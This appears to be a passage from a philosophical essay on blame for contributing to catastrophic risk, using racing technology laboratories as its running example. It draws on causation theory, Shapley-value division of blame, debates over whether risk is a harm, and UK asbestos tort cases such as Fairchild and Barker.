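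His score can be tiny even if he thinks fairly well of his neighbours. Suppose he gives each of the other ninety-nine an independent one-in-five chance of overfishing. His choice matters only if exactly nine of them overfish. The probability of that is about 0.17 per cent, whereas an equal share of the blame would be 1 per cent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed that scores could fall well below an equal share, and called this "somewhat disconcerting".

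If the laboratories share one flaw, they are in the same position as the fishermen, and each one's contribution counts as zero. Ninety-one fishermen could save the fish by holding back, though one alone would achieve nothing. This is an exception to Chappell's claim in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are usually equally good reasons for the whole group not to bother.

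The scores also depend on when people choose. In Vallentyne's example, two people fire at a victim at the same moment, and each bullet is enough to kill him. If each of them had been only 1 per cent likely to fire, each raised the chance of his death from about 2 per cent to 100, so each is almost fully responsible. But if one chooses first and makes the death certain, the other does not raise the probability at all. Similarly, if the founders of the three laboratories all decided on the same day, and none of them had been likely to go ahead, each raised the risk by nearly 10 points. A fourth founder who copies the design today adds nothing to the risk. Some people will think the fourth founder less guilty than the others, but it is hard to believe that he is completely innocent.

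Parfit rejects the view that only the effects of single acts matter. He finds it absurd to conclude, in a case like Two Snipers, that neither person acts wrongly. He proposes that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently. If we extend this from harms to risks, the laboratories with the shared flaw form such a group, and each would be acting wrongly even though none raises the risk on its own.

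Chappell also favours the philosopher Donald Regan's idea that we should be disposed to cooperate with like-minded people to bring about the best result we can reach together. He sees no point in acting as though others were willing to cooperate when they are not. So he would condemn fishermen who refused a workable agreement, but not a fisherman whose neighbours would never have accepted one.

### Lowering the risk or avoiding being a cause

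Another solution also counts a person's chance of being a cause, but only as a tie-breaker. Beckers defends this with a case in which the two aims conflict. A bomb will explode if either of its two switches is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first assassin will turn on the first switch. He has to decide whether to turn on the second.

If only the first switch is on, two detonators work, and one of them works only because the second switch is off. If both switches are on, the only working detonator does not depend on the second switch. If only the second switch is on, the explosion depends entirely on it.

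| Second assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice is a cause of it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on | 100% | 40% |
| Switch off | 60% | 60% |

The second assassin turns his switch on, the first leaves his off, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin chose the option that was less likely to make him a cause, yet he is plainly responsible. Beckers's explanation is that the assassin knowingly raised the probability of the explosion from 60 to 100 per cent. Beckers reaches the same figures with all three of the definitions of causation he compares, although it may seem odd that leaving a switch off could cause an explosion.

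Beckers concludes that we should first make the harm as unlikely as possible, and then, among the options that do this equally well, choose the one least likely to make us a cause of it. The second step deals with cases like a firing squad of ten in which each member is certain that the others will shoot. None of them raises the probability of death, so on the first step alone nobody would be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. With the second step, they are all responsible, provided that they caused the death, because each could have held his fire without making death more likely.

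If a researcher's replacement would be equally careful, resigning is better on this ranking, as it was on avoidance potential. If her replacement would be very slightly more careless, staying is better. After a catastrophe, she would be responsible for having stayed in the first case but not in the second, even if the difference in risk was one in a billion. Beckers also has a graded measure that gives some weight to the chance of being a cause, but it changes just as abruptly, because it considers that chance only among the options that make the outcome least likely. A more plausible view would let a large reduction in her chance of being a cause outweigh a negligible increase in the risk, though we would then need to say how to weigh one against the other.

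### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern also use only probabilities, but they begin with the group. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if its members had coordinated, and reduce the group's blame according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen are greatly to blame as a group if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, but hardly to blame if no two of them speak the same language.

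They then divide the blame by the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. A member's Shapley value is the average amount he adds to the group's blame when he joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Friedenberg and Halpern choose it because it is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame, renaming people must not change their shares, and a person who adds at least as much blame to every group in one situation as in another must get at least as large a share in the first.

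To apply this to the laboratories, we can ignore costs and measure a group's blame by how much the risk would fall if its members closed and the others carried on.

| Order of joining the group | Added with separate dangers | Added with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 8.1 points | 0 |
| Second laboratory | 9.0 points | 0 |
| Third laboratory | 10.0 points | 10 points |
| Average, which is each laboratory's share | about 9.0 points | about 3.3 points |

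The shares add up to 27.1 points in one case and 10 in the other, so they account for all of the risk. We also don't need to choose a level of risk that counts as serious. When the dangers are separate, the amateur with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe gets a share of about 0.09 points, which seems about right.

Some shares are harder to accept because the method divides blame according to people's power to prevent the outcome, whether or not they helped to cause it. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that rejects a good bill. By their calculation, even a member who voted for the bill has a degree of blame of about 0.022, and her only failing was that she did not put pressure on the others. (A member with the same beliefs who voted against it has about 0.073.)

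The researcher's replacement is a more awkward case. Suppose there is only one laboratory, with a 10 per cent danger that would disappear only if both the researcher and her replacement refused the job. Neither can lower the risk alone, so the Shapley value assigns each of them five percentage points, although the replacement has never worked there. We could leave the replacement out of the group and treat her willingness as a fact about the world, but then the researcher can change nothing and her share falls to zero. Her share therefore depends on who is in the group, which the Shapley value does not determine. We could count only people who helped to cause the risk, which would put the blame on the researcher, but that would bring back the idea of contribution that the view was supposed to replace.

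Some groups' blame may not divide among their members at all. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so we cannot say how much of it is due to each. Cooper would presumably reject the condition that individual shares must add up to the group's blame.

Shares are also a poor guide to what to do. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can rescue. Four others are ready to do it, and you could save ten people elsewhere. If you joined the rescue, your equal share of the credit would be twenty lives, which is also your Shapley value. But you should save the ten, because the miners will live without your help. In a second case, only you and three others can save the hundred, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share would be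 twenty-five lives, but you should join the rescue because otherwise all hundred will die. Likewise, a laboratory's share of 3.3 points does not mean that closing it would lower the risk by 3.3 points.

A defender of the probability view could say that dividing the blame completes the view, because the group's blame is still a difference between two probabilities and disappears if the group had no feasible way of lowering the risk. But anyone who accepts that a laboratory is to blame for 3.3 points of a risk it could not reduce by closing has given up the claim that only a person's own effect on the probability counts. The most defensible combination is to decide what the researcher should do by her own effect on the risk, including any effect on whether others cooperate, and to decide how much blame she bears by her share of the group's blame. She could then be right that resigning would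 be pointless and still bear part of the blame for a danger that the laboratories could have agreed to remove.

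## Whether being put at risk is a harm, or a wrong without a harm

If the technology proves safe, the laboratories will share blame only if creating the danger was wrong in itself. It may have been wrong because living in danger is already a harm. If so, that harm has already happened, and the sufficient-set accounts apply to it unchanged. Each of the three laboratories would be a cause of it, as each shoveller was a cause of Robinson's death. On Braham and van Hees's theory, a researcher who chose her work freely and could reasonably have left would be responsible for the harm today, even if no catastrophe comes. When we treated a level of risk as the outcome, the laboratories were also causes of it, but we had no reason to object to that outcome for its own sake.

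Philosophers usually test the idea that being put at risk is a harm with a case of Russian roulette played on someone who is asleep. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) discusses a version in which Shooter goes into her housemate Target's room, points a revolver at her and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and Shooter never does it again. If Shooter confessed, Target might be frightened, buy a lock or move out, all of which would harm her. But suppose Target never finds out. Nearly everyone agrees that Shooter did something seriously wrong, but it is much less clear that Target is worse off.

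Bowen argues that the game did not harm Target, though he admits that it would be convenient if it had. Many people think that the law may restrict what we do only to prevent harm to others, that a right is stronger the more harm it protects us from, and that we may use force in defence only in proportion to the harm we avert. If the game had harmed Target, these ideas would all help to explain why somebody may stop Shooter.

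### Wanting not to be in danger

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that an unwanted risk harms the person who faces it. Like several others in this debate, she uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harming someone as setting back one of that person's legitimate interests. She holds that we have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so Shooter harmed Target by setting back that interest. She also argues that, other things being equal, people prefer not to risk being hurt. If getting what we prefer is good for us, a risk we would have preferred to avoid leaves us worse off even if we are never hurt.

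Critics have asked which preferences Finkelstein means. People's actual preferences can be bad for them, as when a man who doesn't know he has become allergic to cherries wants a slice of cherry pie. But if we go by what people would prefer if they knew everything, the risk disappears, because a fully informed Target would know the chamber was empty. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this. Before he eats, a man can know all there is to know, including that cherries make him ill half the time, and still not know whether this slice will, so he can still prefer not to take the chance.

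Bowen's own objection is that we want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid harm. He borrows the example of Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan doesn't go, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, Target wants nobody to play roulette on her only because she wants to stay alive. She does stay alive, so on Bowen's view the risk did her no harm.

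Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, holds that our interest in not being put at risk of injury derives from our interest in not being injured. He thinks that only a setback to a core interest, such as life or health, is a harm.

Bowen allows that a risk might harm someone who wants safety for its own sake. But the same risk would not harm a neighbour who wanted safety only as a way of staying alive, and playing Shooter's game on the neighbour would surely be just as wrong. So even if some risks harm some people, the harm cannot be what makes the game wrong.

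Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, still defends the desire-based view, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular. The view may apply better to the laboratories than to the revolver. A mother might want, for its own sake, that humanity's survival not depend on a commercial race, much as she might not want to live under a dictator even if he treated her well. The race frustrates that desire as soon as it begins. But other people would gladly accept the risk in return for new medicines, and babies have no opinion about it. The desire-based view therefore implies that, by putting them at risk, the laboratories harm the mother but not her baby, even though the same catastrophe would kill them both.

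### Losing safe options

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that risk harms people by leaving them with fewer safe options. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam can no longer safely walk there, even if he never wanted to and never learns about the trap. Oberdiek follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that autonomy requires an adequate range of acceptable options, and concludes that the trap sets back Adam's interest in autonomy. He says the same about a bullet that just misses a man's head. The man was not free to step to his left, because doing so would have killed him.

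A review on the legal website Jotwell doubts that Oberdiek has shown how a risk that nobody notices reduces anyone's autonomy. Placani objects that Oberdiek has identified the wrong feature of the case. A man who survived an attempt on his life would be unlikely to complain that he had been unable to step to the left. Firing at someone in a coma is just as wrong, even though it takes no options from her, since she has none to lose.

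Target's being asleep causes a related difficulty. If the gun had fired, Shooter would have taken away every choice Target was ever going to make. Bowen points out that because it didn't fire, she took away none of them and only risked doing so. He adds that a baby has no autonomy to set back, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby matters at least as much.

A danger to the whole world also differs from a trap on a path because the trap makes only that path worse, so Adam can take another. If the laboratories' technology could kill everyone, no option is safer than any other. Oberdiek could reply that the danger makes every long-term plan less secure, including the plan to raise a child. But in discussing a similar view, Bowen agrees with the philosopher Jonathan Herington that people can enjoy the benefits of planning as long as they believe they are safe. The danger disrupts people's plans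 only once they know about it.

### Treating somebody as a target

Placani accepts that only a setback to a core interest is a harm, but argues that risk can set back such an interest. Perry's own list of core interests includes dignity. Placani argues that someone who acts in order to hurt another person denies her equal moral standing and so sets back her interest in dignity, whether or not he succeeds. In one of Placani's examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, but gives up when a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is worse off for having been her daughter's target.

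Bowen thinks Placani's account reverses the order of explanation. Playing roulette on people is disrespectful because we have a duty not to put them at risk, so the disrespect cannot be the source of the duty. The account also makes risk unlike other harms. A tree that falls on a man by itself harms him as much as one that someone drops on him. But the risk of a tree falling by itself involves no disrespect, so on Placani's account that risk could not harm him. Rowe adds that the victim is insulted just as much if the gun cannot fire and the attacker doesn't know it. If so, the harm comes from the attack and not from the risk.

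Placani defends her view only for people who aim at harm. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more exciting but would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Shooter, who plays for fun, is closer to Martin than to the daughter. The researcher, who doesn't want the danger at all, has even less in common with the daughter. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks may also set back people's dignity, but leaves open which ones do. To cover the researcher, her account would therefore need a further argument that carrying on despite a known danger shows the same lack of respect as aiming at harm.

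### Whether a risk can affect anyone

Rowe's objection in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* applies whichever interest we choose. He asks how a probability could interfere with any interest, and considers subjective and objective probabilities in turn.

Suppose Beth means to kill Adam. She loads a six-chambered revolver with what she thinks is one bullet, but it is a blank. When she pulls the trigger, she reasonably believes she has a one-in-six chance of killing him. Rowe argues that this chance exists only in Beth's mind, and that her belief cannot set back Adam's interests.

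For objective probabilities, Rowe uses his lottery machine and asks when the harm to Adam would begin. There is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and the outcome is settled once it draws a ball, so the harm could only begin while the balls are tumbling. But someone who looked after Adam's interests, and knew of a perfect prediction that the gun would not fire, would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. He concludes that the tumbling balls do Adam no harm.

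Stefánsson argues that a risk anyone could rule out in this way was never an objective risk, so the example does not show that objective risks are harmless. If nobody could rule it out, Adam's guardian may well be willing to pay, and we can say that the harm begins when Beth presses the button. The risk sets back Adam's interest in safety even if he never knows about it, much as hot weather can make it unsafe to go running even if the runner hasn't noticed the heat.

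This may meet Rowe's objection, but it doesn't show that Adam lost anything. A guardian would pay to stop the machine in order to keep Adam alive, just as a homeowner buys a smoke alarm because she doesn't want to die in a fire. Neither needs to think the risk is a harm as well. And Perry can say that the interest in safety also derives from an interest in not getting hurt.

Bowen assumes that an event harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. On that assumption, a laboratory that shares its flaw with two others does not harm anyone by adding to a risk that would be just as high without it, even if the risk is a harm. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends the rival view that an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. On this view, if we use the NESS test for causation, all three laboratories harm the people they endanger. The sufficient-set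 accounts therefore apply without change only if risk is a harm and people can harm others without making a difference to them, and both ideas are disputed.

### Fear and precautions

Nobody disputes that the fear of a risk can be a harm. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, denies that being at risk is in itself a loss of well-being. She accepts that risks have harmful consequences, such as distress, but thinks that these consequences explain what is wrong with imposing a risk in only a narrow range of cases. They can't explain what is wrong with Shooter's game, because Target slept through it and never heard about it.

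Unlike a sleeping victim, many people know about the laboratories and worry, and some may change their lives as a result. Suppose a couple decide not to have children because three laboratories are racing to build the technology, though two would have been enough to put them off. They have already suffered a real loss, and each laboratory is a NESS cause of it. This is the clearest case in which the researcher may already have contributed to a harm, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

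For the same reason, fear is a poor measure of what she has done. Fear depends on what people believe, so a laboratory that worked in secret would cause less fear than one that published its test results, and a tester who warned the public about a flaw would cause more than the engineer who introduced it. The couple's loss is serious, but it is not what makes a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone objectionable, because most of us would object just as strongly if nobody outside the laboratories knew of the risk.

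### Counting the same harm twice

If risk is a harm, people who are first at risk and then hurt seem to suffer two harms. Bowen imagines that someone exposes one victim to a 50 per cent chance of an electric shock and another to a 25 per cent chance of the same shock. Both receive it. They seem obviously to have suffered equally, but if the greater risk was the greater harm, the first victim has suffered more. He finds this even harder to believe about natural dangers. If lightning strikes two people, we would not say that one suffered more because it had been more likely to hit her.

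Finkelstein and Placani reply that the final harm absorbs the risk. Placani compares the risk to a seed and the injury to the plant that grows from it. Once we have the plant, we don't also count the seed. Bowen tests this with a rough scale on which the shock is a harm of 100 and the harm of the risk is 100 times the probability of the shock.

| | Victim with a 50% risk | Victim with a 25% risk |
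|---|---|---|
| Harm if the shock never comes | 50 | 25 |
| Harm if it comes and we add the two | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if it comes and absorbs the risk | 100 | 100 |
| How much worse the shock makes things, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

Absorption makes the totals equal, but the last row shows that it also has the strange result that the same shock makes less difference to the person who was in more danger. A defender of absorption could use a different scale, but some version of the problem remains as long as greater risks do more harm. Bowen also sees no principled reason why the harm of the risk should last only if the shock never comes.

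On the same scale, the three laboratories with separate dangers have already done harm as bad as about 2.2 billion deaths, because they have put eight billion people at a 27.1 per cent risk. This is so even if all three technologies prove safe and nobody ever knows about the danger. Someone who thinks risk is a harm will want a scale on which it counts for much less. But the smaller the harm of being put at risk, the less it can explain why creating such a danger is so serious.

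Absorption also has an odd effect when several people create the danger. Suppose laboratory A's technology kills everyone, while laboratory B's would have proved safe. If the deaths absorb all of the earlier risk, B has contributed to no harm, though it would have contributed to one if there had been no catastrophe. Placani says more carefully that the final harm absorbs the risks that led to it. The risk from B didn't lead to the deaths, so it remains a further harm to everyone A killed. But then the victims are slightly worse off than if A had killed them in a world without B, which is the kind of conclusion that absorption was supposed to prevent.

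None of this arises if putting people at risk wrongs them without harming them. As Bowen notes, we can then say that the two victims suffered equally but the first was wronged more. Laboratory B wronged people by endangering them, whatever A did later, but we don't have to count that wrong alongside their deaths when working out how badly off they were.

### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson saw that it is hard to explain why putting someone at risk is wrong when no harm results. *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari 2024) quotes a passage in which she says that if she plays Russian roulette on you and there is no bullet under the firing pin, she does not harm you. So she can't have infringed a right of yours by harming you. An obvious solution is that you also have a right not to be put at risk by other people. Thomson saw the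 appeal of such a right but eventually rejected it. Others accept it. Oberdiek bases it on our interest in autonomy, and Perry, who denies that risk is a harm, bases it on the interest in not being at risk.

The philosopher David McCarthy defends the most demanding form of the right not to be put at risk, which is infringed whenever one person imposes any risk on another, however small. A man who makes toast then infringes his neighbour's right, because his toaster might start a fire. McCarthy accepts this because it can be permissible to infringe a right. For example, a man who suddenly falls ill may take a drug from your stockpile without asking if he would otherwise die, even though the drug belongs to you. Smith objects that the reasons for making toast are trivial, so the right would have to matter even less than they do. He finds it jarring that another person's rights could matter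 so little.

McCarthy distinguishes toast from roulette by what people intend. The purpose of the roulette is to impose a risk, whereas the man who makes toast merely knows that he is imposing one. Smith prefers to explain the difference by whether a death would be a normal result, and imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, not to endanger her, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. The researcher doesn't want to endanger anyone either, and the example suggests that this is not much of a defence. She would do better to argue that curing diseases is a far weightier reason than wanting toast. That might justify the risk, but she would be conceding that people have a right against it.

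Bowen sketches a right that does not depend on probabilities. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball resting in a hole with one balanced on the point of a cone. Neither moves, but the lightest breeze would topple the second. Bowen suggests that people have a right not to be harmed by others, and also a right that others not act in ways that could easily have harmed them. On this view, Shooter violated Target's right because there would have been a bullet in the chamber if things had been only slightly different.

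This right resembles the security that Gunnemyr and Touborg describe, but it depends on how the technology could easily have turned out as well as on what people could easily have chosen, so the researcher could violate it even if the technology is in fact safe. Whether she does depends on her colleagues. Suppose that the laboratories share a flaw that could easily have been fatal. If the other two laboratories could also easily have closed, and her replacement could easily have refused the job, then her work alone could easily have determined whether everyone lived or died. If nothing would have stopped the others, her work could not easily have made that difference, and on this reading she violates nobody's right by staying.

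### Explaining the wrong by the act risked

Parr and Slavny think we can explain why risking is wrong without finding anything special about risk. If it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes also wrong to risk doing it, whatever makes the act itself wrong. Suppose a man has promised to collect his daughter from school, and it would be wrong to let her down. It is then also wrong for him to start a long lunch that will probably make him late, and we can explain this without showing that the lunch harmed her or took away her options. Parr and Slavny's Buck-Passing Account says that an act of risking is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the risked act wrong. By their account, Shooter's game was wrong because it raised the probability that she would kill Target.

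Maheshwari agrees that the wrongness of killing explains the wrongness of risking it, but thinks Parr and Slavny describe the connection wrongly. Suppose a killing is wrong partly because of the killer's intention. If Shooter had played roulette in the hope of killing Target, she would have had that intention from the start, and pulling the trigger would not have made it any more probable. Maheshwari also suspects that saying the game was wrong because it raised the probability of a killing only repeats that it was risky.

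Maheshwari's own Simple Account is that risking killing someone is wrong because killing is wrong. She answers Thomson's worry by distinguishing a particular fact from a general one. If no one is killed, "Shooter wrongly killed Target" is not a fact, but "Killing is wrong" is still true. The account also applies when someone fires a gun without knowing it is a fake. Maheshwari doesn't claim that it is the only correct explanation, and she thinks a risk may also be wrong because it reduces someone's freedom. Her account doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The wrongness of killing always counts against driving to work, but the benefits of driving may outweigh it.

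To apply either account to the researcher, we have to decide what she risks doing. If the laboratories share a flaw and someone would replace her, she does not risk causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. But she may still risk being one of the people who kill everyone. In the earlier example, she runs a 10 per cent risk of that if she stays, and no risk if she resigns and only her work from now on matters. If it is wrong to be part of what kills people even when they would have died anyway, both accounts imply that it is also wrong to run an avoidable risk of being part of it.

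This explains why her chance of being a cause, to which Barry and Øverland give weight, should matter even if no catastrophe comes. We lacked that explanation when we judged her by that chance alone. It depends on the premise about actual harms, though, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that Tom did nothing wrong by adding his load to the lake.

### Imposing a risk and taking part in imposing one

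Shooter acted alone, whereas a laboratory may employ thousands of people. Suppose the revolver's trigger is so stiff that it takes six hundred people pulling on a rope to move it. A thousand people pull, and the chamber is empty. None of them did what Shooter did, since none could have moved the trigger alone, and it would still have moved if any one of them had not pulled. If Target's right is only that no individual impose a risk on her, nobody has violated it. Yet what happened to her was no better than when Shooter pulled the trigger alone.

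We could say that each of the thousand people imposed the whole risk, because each was a NESS cause of it. But then it is hard to measure the wrong by counting infringements, as McCarthy does when he compares endangering one neighbour with endangering a million people downstream. A thousand people on the rope would commit a thousand infringements against Target, while Shooter committed one, though Target was in equal danger both times. If a thousand employees did the work of a hundred, they would commit ten times as many infringements without making anybody less safe.

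It seems better to say that the people on the rope imposed one risk together and that each took part. Placani allows for risks that "multiple agents" impose, though she doesn't discuss how responsibility would pass to each of them. Target then has one right against all of them, and each has a duty not to join in violating it. We can use the NESS test to identify who took part in creating the danger, since each person's pull, together with those of 599 others, was just enough to move the trigger, but the test doesn't measure how seriously each person wronged Target.

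Saying that someone imposes a risk also usually suggests that she has some control over whether other people face it. The head of a laboratory has that control if he can decide whether to build the technology, but the researcher and the electrician do not. If the laboratories pose separate dangers, each imposes a risk by its own decisions, and its staff take part in imposing it. If the laboratories share a flaw, none of them can control whether the risk exists while the others carry on, so the three impose it jointly.

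It is therefore more accurate to say that the researcher takes part in imposing a risk than that she imposes one. This does not excuse her, just as the people on the rope cannot defend themselves by saying that they merely took part. She can still object that she was not needed, and appealing to rights does not answer that objection. Someone who thinks we have no duty to avoid joining in what others will do anyway will think that Target has a complaint against the group but not against its unnecessary members.

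### When those who create the danger share it

Shooter ran no risk herself, but a researcher whose technology kills everyone will die too. Suppose the revolver is built so that if it fires, it kills Shooter as well as Target. She still has no right to play, because she can accept the risk for herself but not for Target, and Placani lists lack of consent as one of the conditions that make a risk wrongful. The disrespect may be less, because Shooter no longer treats Target's life as worth less than her own, but she still treats it as hers to gamble with.

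Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from the freedom to drive, so the shared danger may seem fair. Legal theorists call such risks reciprocal. *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Hurd 2003) examines the jurist George Fletcher's theory, which contrasts them with risks that run only one way. The laboratories' risk falls on everybody, but only a small number of people create it. A farmer who has never heard of the laboratories endangers nobody in return. The three laboratories also endanger one another, which may weaken any complaint their staff have against rival laboratories, but not the farmer's complaint.

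Each person's complaint against any other would be weaker if almost everybody contributed to the risk. This is true of traffic fumes, since most people who suffer from them also drive or ride in vehicles that produce them. Some of the people whom the laboratories endanger are customers, whose payments help keep the race going. They may have less reason to complain than the farmer, but paying for a useful product does not mean accepting a one-in-ten chance of dying for it, especially if nobody told them about the chance. They also cannot accept it on behalf of their children.

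## How the law separates contributing to risk from contributing to harm

Suppose the farmer who had never heard of the laboratories reads about them and goes to court. He would have to sue in tort, the branch of law that lets people claim compensation for injuries. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, explains that conduct, "no matter how dangerous or heinous", doesn't make anyone liable in tort unless it causes an injury that the law recognises. The laboratories haven't injured the farmer, so he would almost certainly get no compensation. A court might order them to stop, but only if he could show that an injury was imminent.

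Criminal courts, by contrast, often punish people who have hurt nobody. Wright, the legal scholar who named the NESS test, says that tort law deals with wrongs to particular people, while a crime also wrongs the public by undermining everyone's security.

Tort cases are especially hard when someone has certainly been injured but cannot show who injured them. In several such cases since the 1950s, on appeal from Scotland and England, British judges have had to decide whether contributing to a risk could be enough for liability.

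### From contributing to a disease to contributing to its risk

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had breathed in dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could claim for his lung disease if the dust from that one source had "materially contributed" to it. Lord Reid counted any contribution as material unless it was negligible. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Rodger observed that a claimant can win on this test even if he would have been injured anyway.

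Lady Hale noted in the same case that if two people independently shoot a man at the same moment and kill him, each is fully liable for his death. This is the same conclusion that Braham and van Hees reach about Two Snipers. But Wright argues that a defendant is not liable for harm that would have happened without anybody's wrongdoing. A careless laboratory that had helped cause a catastrophe could not escape liability by pointing to two equally careless rivals, but it might if an asteroid had been about to do the same damage.

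*McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972) went further. McGhee worked in brick kilns and developed dermatitis from the dust. His employer was not at fault for the dust in the kilns, but it should have provided showers. Without them, he cycled home with dust on his skin. The longer the dust stayed there, the greater his chance of dermatitis, but doctors could not tell whether the extra time had contributed to it. The Lords decided that materially increasing the risk was enough to make the employer liable. Lord Salmon said the difference between increasing the risk of a disease and contributing to the disease might interest "students of philosophy", but he thought it "far too unreal" for judges to take into account.

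In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords let victims and their widows sue any employer who had materially increased the risk of a disease, even though they could not prove which employer had caused it. The men had breathed in asbestos dust while working for different employers, each of whom had failed to protect them, and had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal. A single fibre may be enough to cause it, so nobody could show whose asbestos was responsible. All the claims would have failed the but-for test, although at least one employer must have caused each man's disease. Lord Bingham said that if such claims failed, an employer could make itself immune by hiring only people who had already breathed in too much asbestos elsewhere. This is a practical argument against accepting the excuse that the harm might have happened anyway.

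The exception is narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a doctor negligently allowed a baby to receive too much oxygen. The oxygen might have caused the baby's blindness, but so might any of four conditions he had. The Lords refused to treat the added risk as enough to prove causation. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann explained that the exception applies only when the other possible causes work in the same way as the defendant's.

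If people survived a catastrophe and knew that one of three similar AI systems had caused it, but not which one, they would be in a similar position to the asbestos victims. If a natural epidemic might equally have killed their relatives, their position would be closer to the baby's. In either case, each laboratory would have risked contributing to the harm, and the harm would have happened, whereas in the researcher's case it has not happened yet.

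### When the risk counts as the damage

Mr Barker died of mesothelioma in 1996. He had worked with asbestos for six weeks in 1958 at one company, for about half a year in 1962 at another, and later for short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent and had no known insurer. The second, by then called Corus, argued that it should pay only for its share of the risk.

Most of the UK House of Lords agreed. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if a company is liable for creating a risk, the risk is the damage it caused. Unlike a death, a risk can be divided into larger and smaller shares, just as someone who buys more raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning. He also thought dividing liability was fairer. Someone who caused a harm should not pay less because others caused it too, but that reasoning does not apply to someone who might not have caused it at all.

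This resembles the proposal to treat the probability of a catastrophe as the thing contributed to, but the court used each employer's contribution to the risk to divide up the compensation for an actual death, not to compensate anyone for the risk itself. If creating the risk were the damage, every worker who had breathed in the dust would have suffered it, and the healthy ones could sue as well. Lord Hoffmann ruled this out, because the exception applies only once somebody has the disease. Lord Scott added that, once that happens, the employers' shares of the risk and those from any other exposure add up to 100 per cent.

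Even Corus's barrister had declined to argue that the damage was the risk, because he did not want healthy people to be able to sue. Lord Rodger dissented, saying his colleagues were rewriting the earlier cases. None of the victims in *Fairchild* had claimed compensation for a risk. He also quoted an earlier judge, who had asked scornfully whether two dogs that together killed a sheep had each half killed it. Lady Hale agreed with him that the damage was the disease. But she voted with the majority because the companies might have caused no harm, and she thought it fair for them to pay in proportion to the risk they had created.

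American courts had already divided liability in a similar way for DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Some 300 companies had made it, and the daughters could not find out whose product their mothers had taken. Courts in California and New York made each company pay according to its share of the national market. New York's highest court held that a company could be liable to a daughter even if it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took, because it had contributed to the danger to women in general.

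### Parliament's reply

Dividing liability by risk meant that victims lost money whenever one of their former employers was bankrupt. Trade unions, support groups, lawyers and Labour MPs campaigned against the ruling, according to *Compensation Act*, an account by Thompsons, a law firm that represents victims. Section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Compensation Act 2006* then made each responsible employer liable for all the damage caused by mesothelioma, though an employer that pays can claim contributions from the others.

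Suppose a worker's damages would come to £100,000. Employer A created 40 per cent of the risk and is still in business, while the employers who created the rest are bankrupt and uninsured.

| Rule | What A pays if the worker gets mesothelioma | What A pays if he stays healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but-for test | Nothing, since A's asbestos was probably not the cause | Nothing |
| Liability by share of risk, as in the 2006 ruling | £40,000 | Nothing |
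| Liability for the whole damage, as in the 2006 Act | £100,000 | Nothing |

The Act applies whether an employer is liable for "having materially increased a risk or for any other reason". Parliament therefore changed who pays without deciding whether these employers had caused the disease or only increased the risk of it. The change applies only to mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal extended the *Fairchild* exception to lung cancer caused by asbestos. The At Work Partnership reports that each defendant had to pay only its own portion of the damages, so the claimant recovered only part of them. The UK Supreme Court has described the special rules as an "enclave", and they offer little basis for a general theory of responsibility for risk.

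### People whom the risk has not yet harmed

The claimant in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) had a lump that his doctor negligently told him was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay in treating it reduced his chance of surviving for ten years without the disease from 42 per cent to 25 per cent. Even with prompt treatment he would probably not have been cured, so he could not show on the balance of probabilities that the delay had prevented a cure. He asked instead for compensation for the lost chance, and the House of Lords refused by three votes to two.

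In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007), asbestos had left workers with pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue around the lungs that usually cause no symptoms. The plaques showed that the workers had breathed in asbestos and so faced a higher risk of serious disease, which frightened some of them. The House of Lords held that the plaques, the risk and the anxiety were not injuries the workers could sue for, either separately or together.

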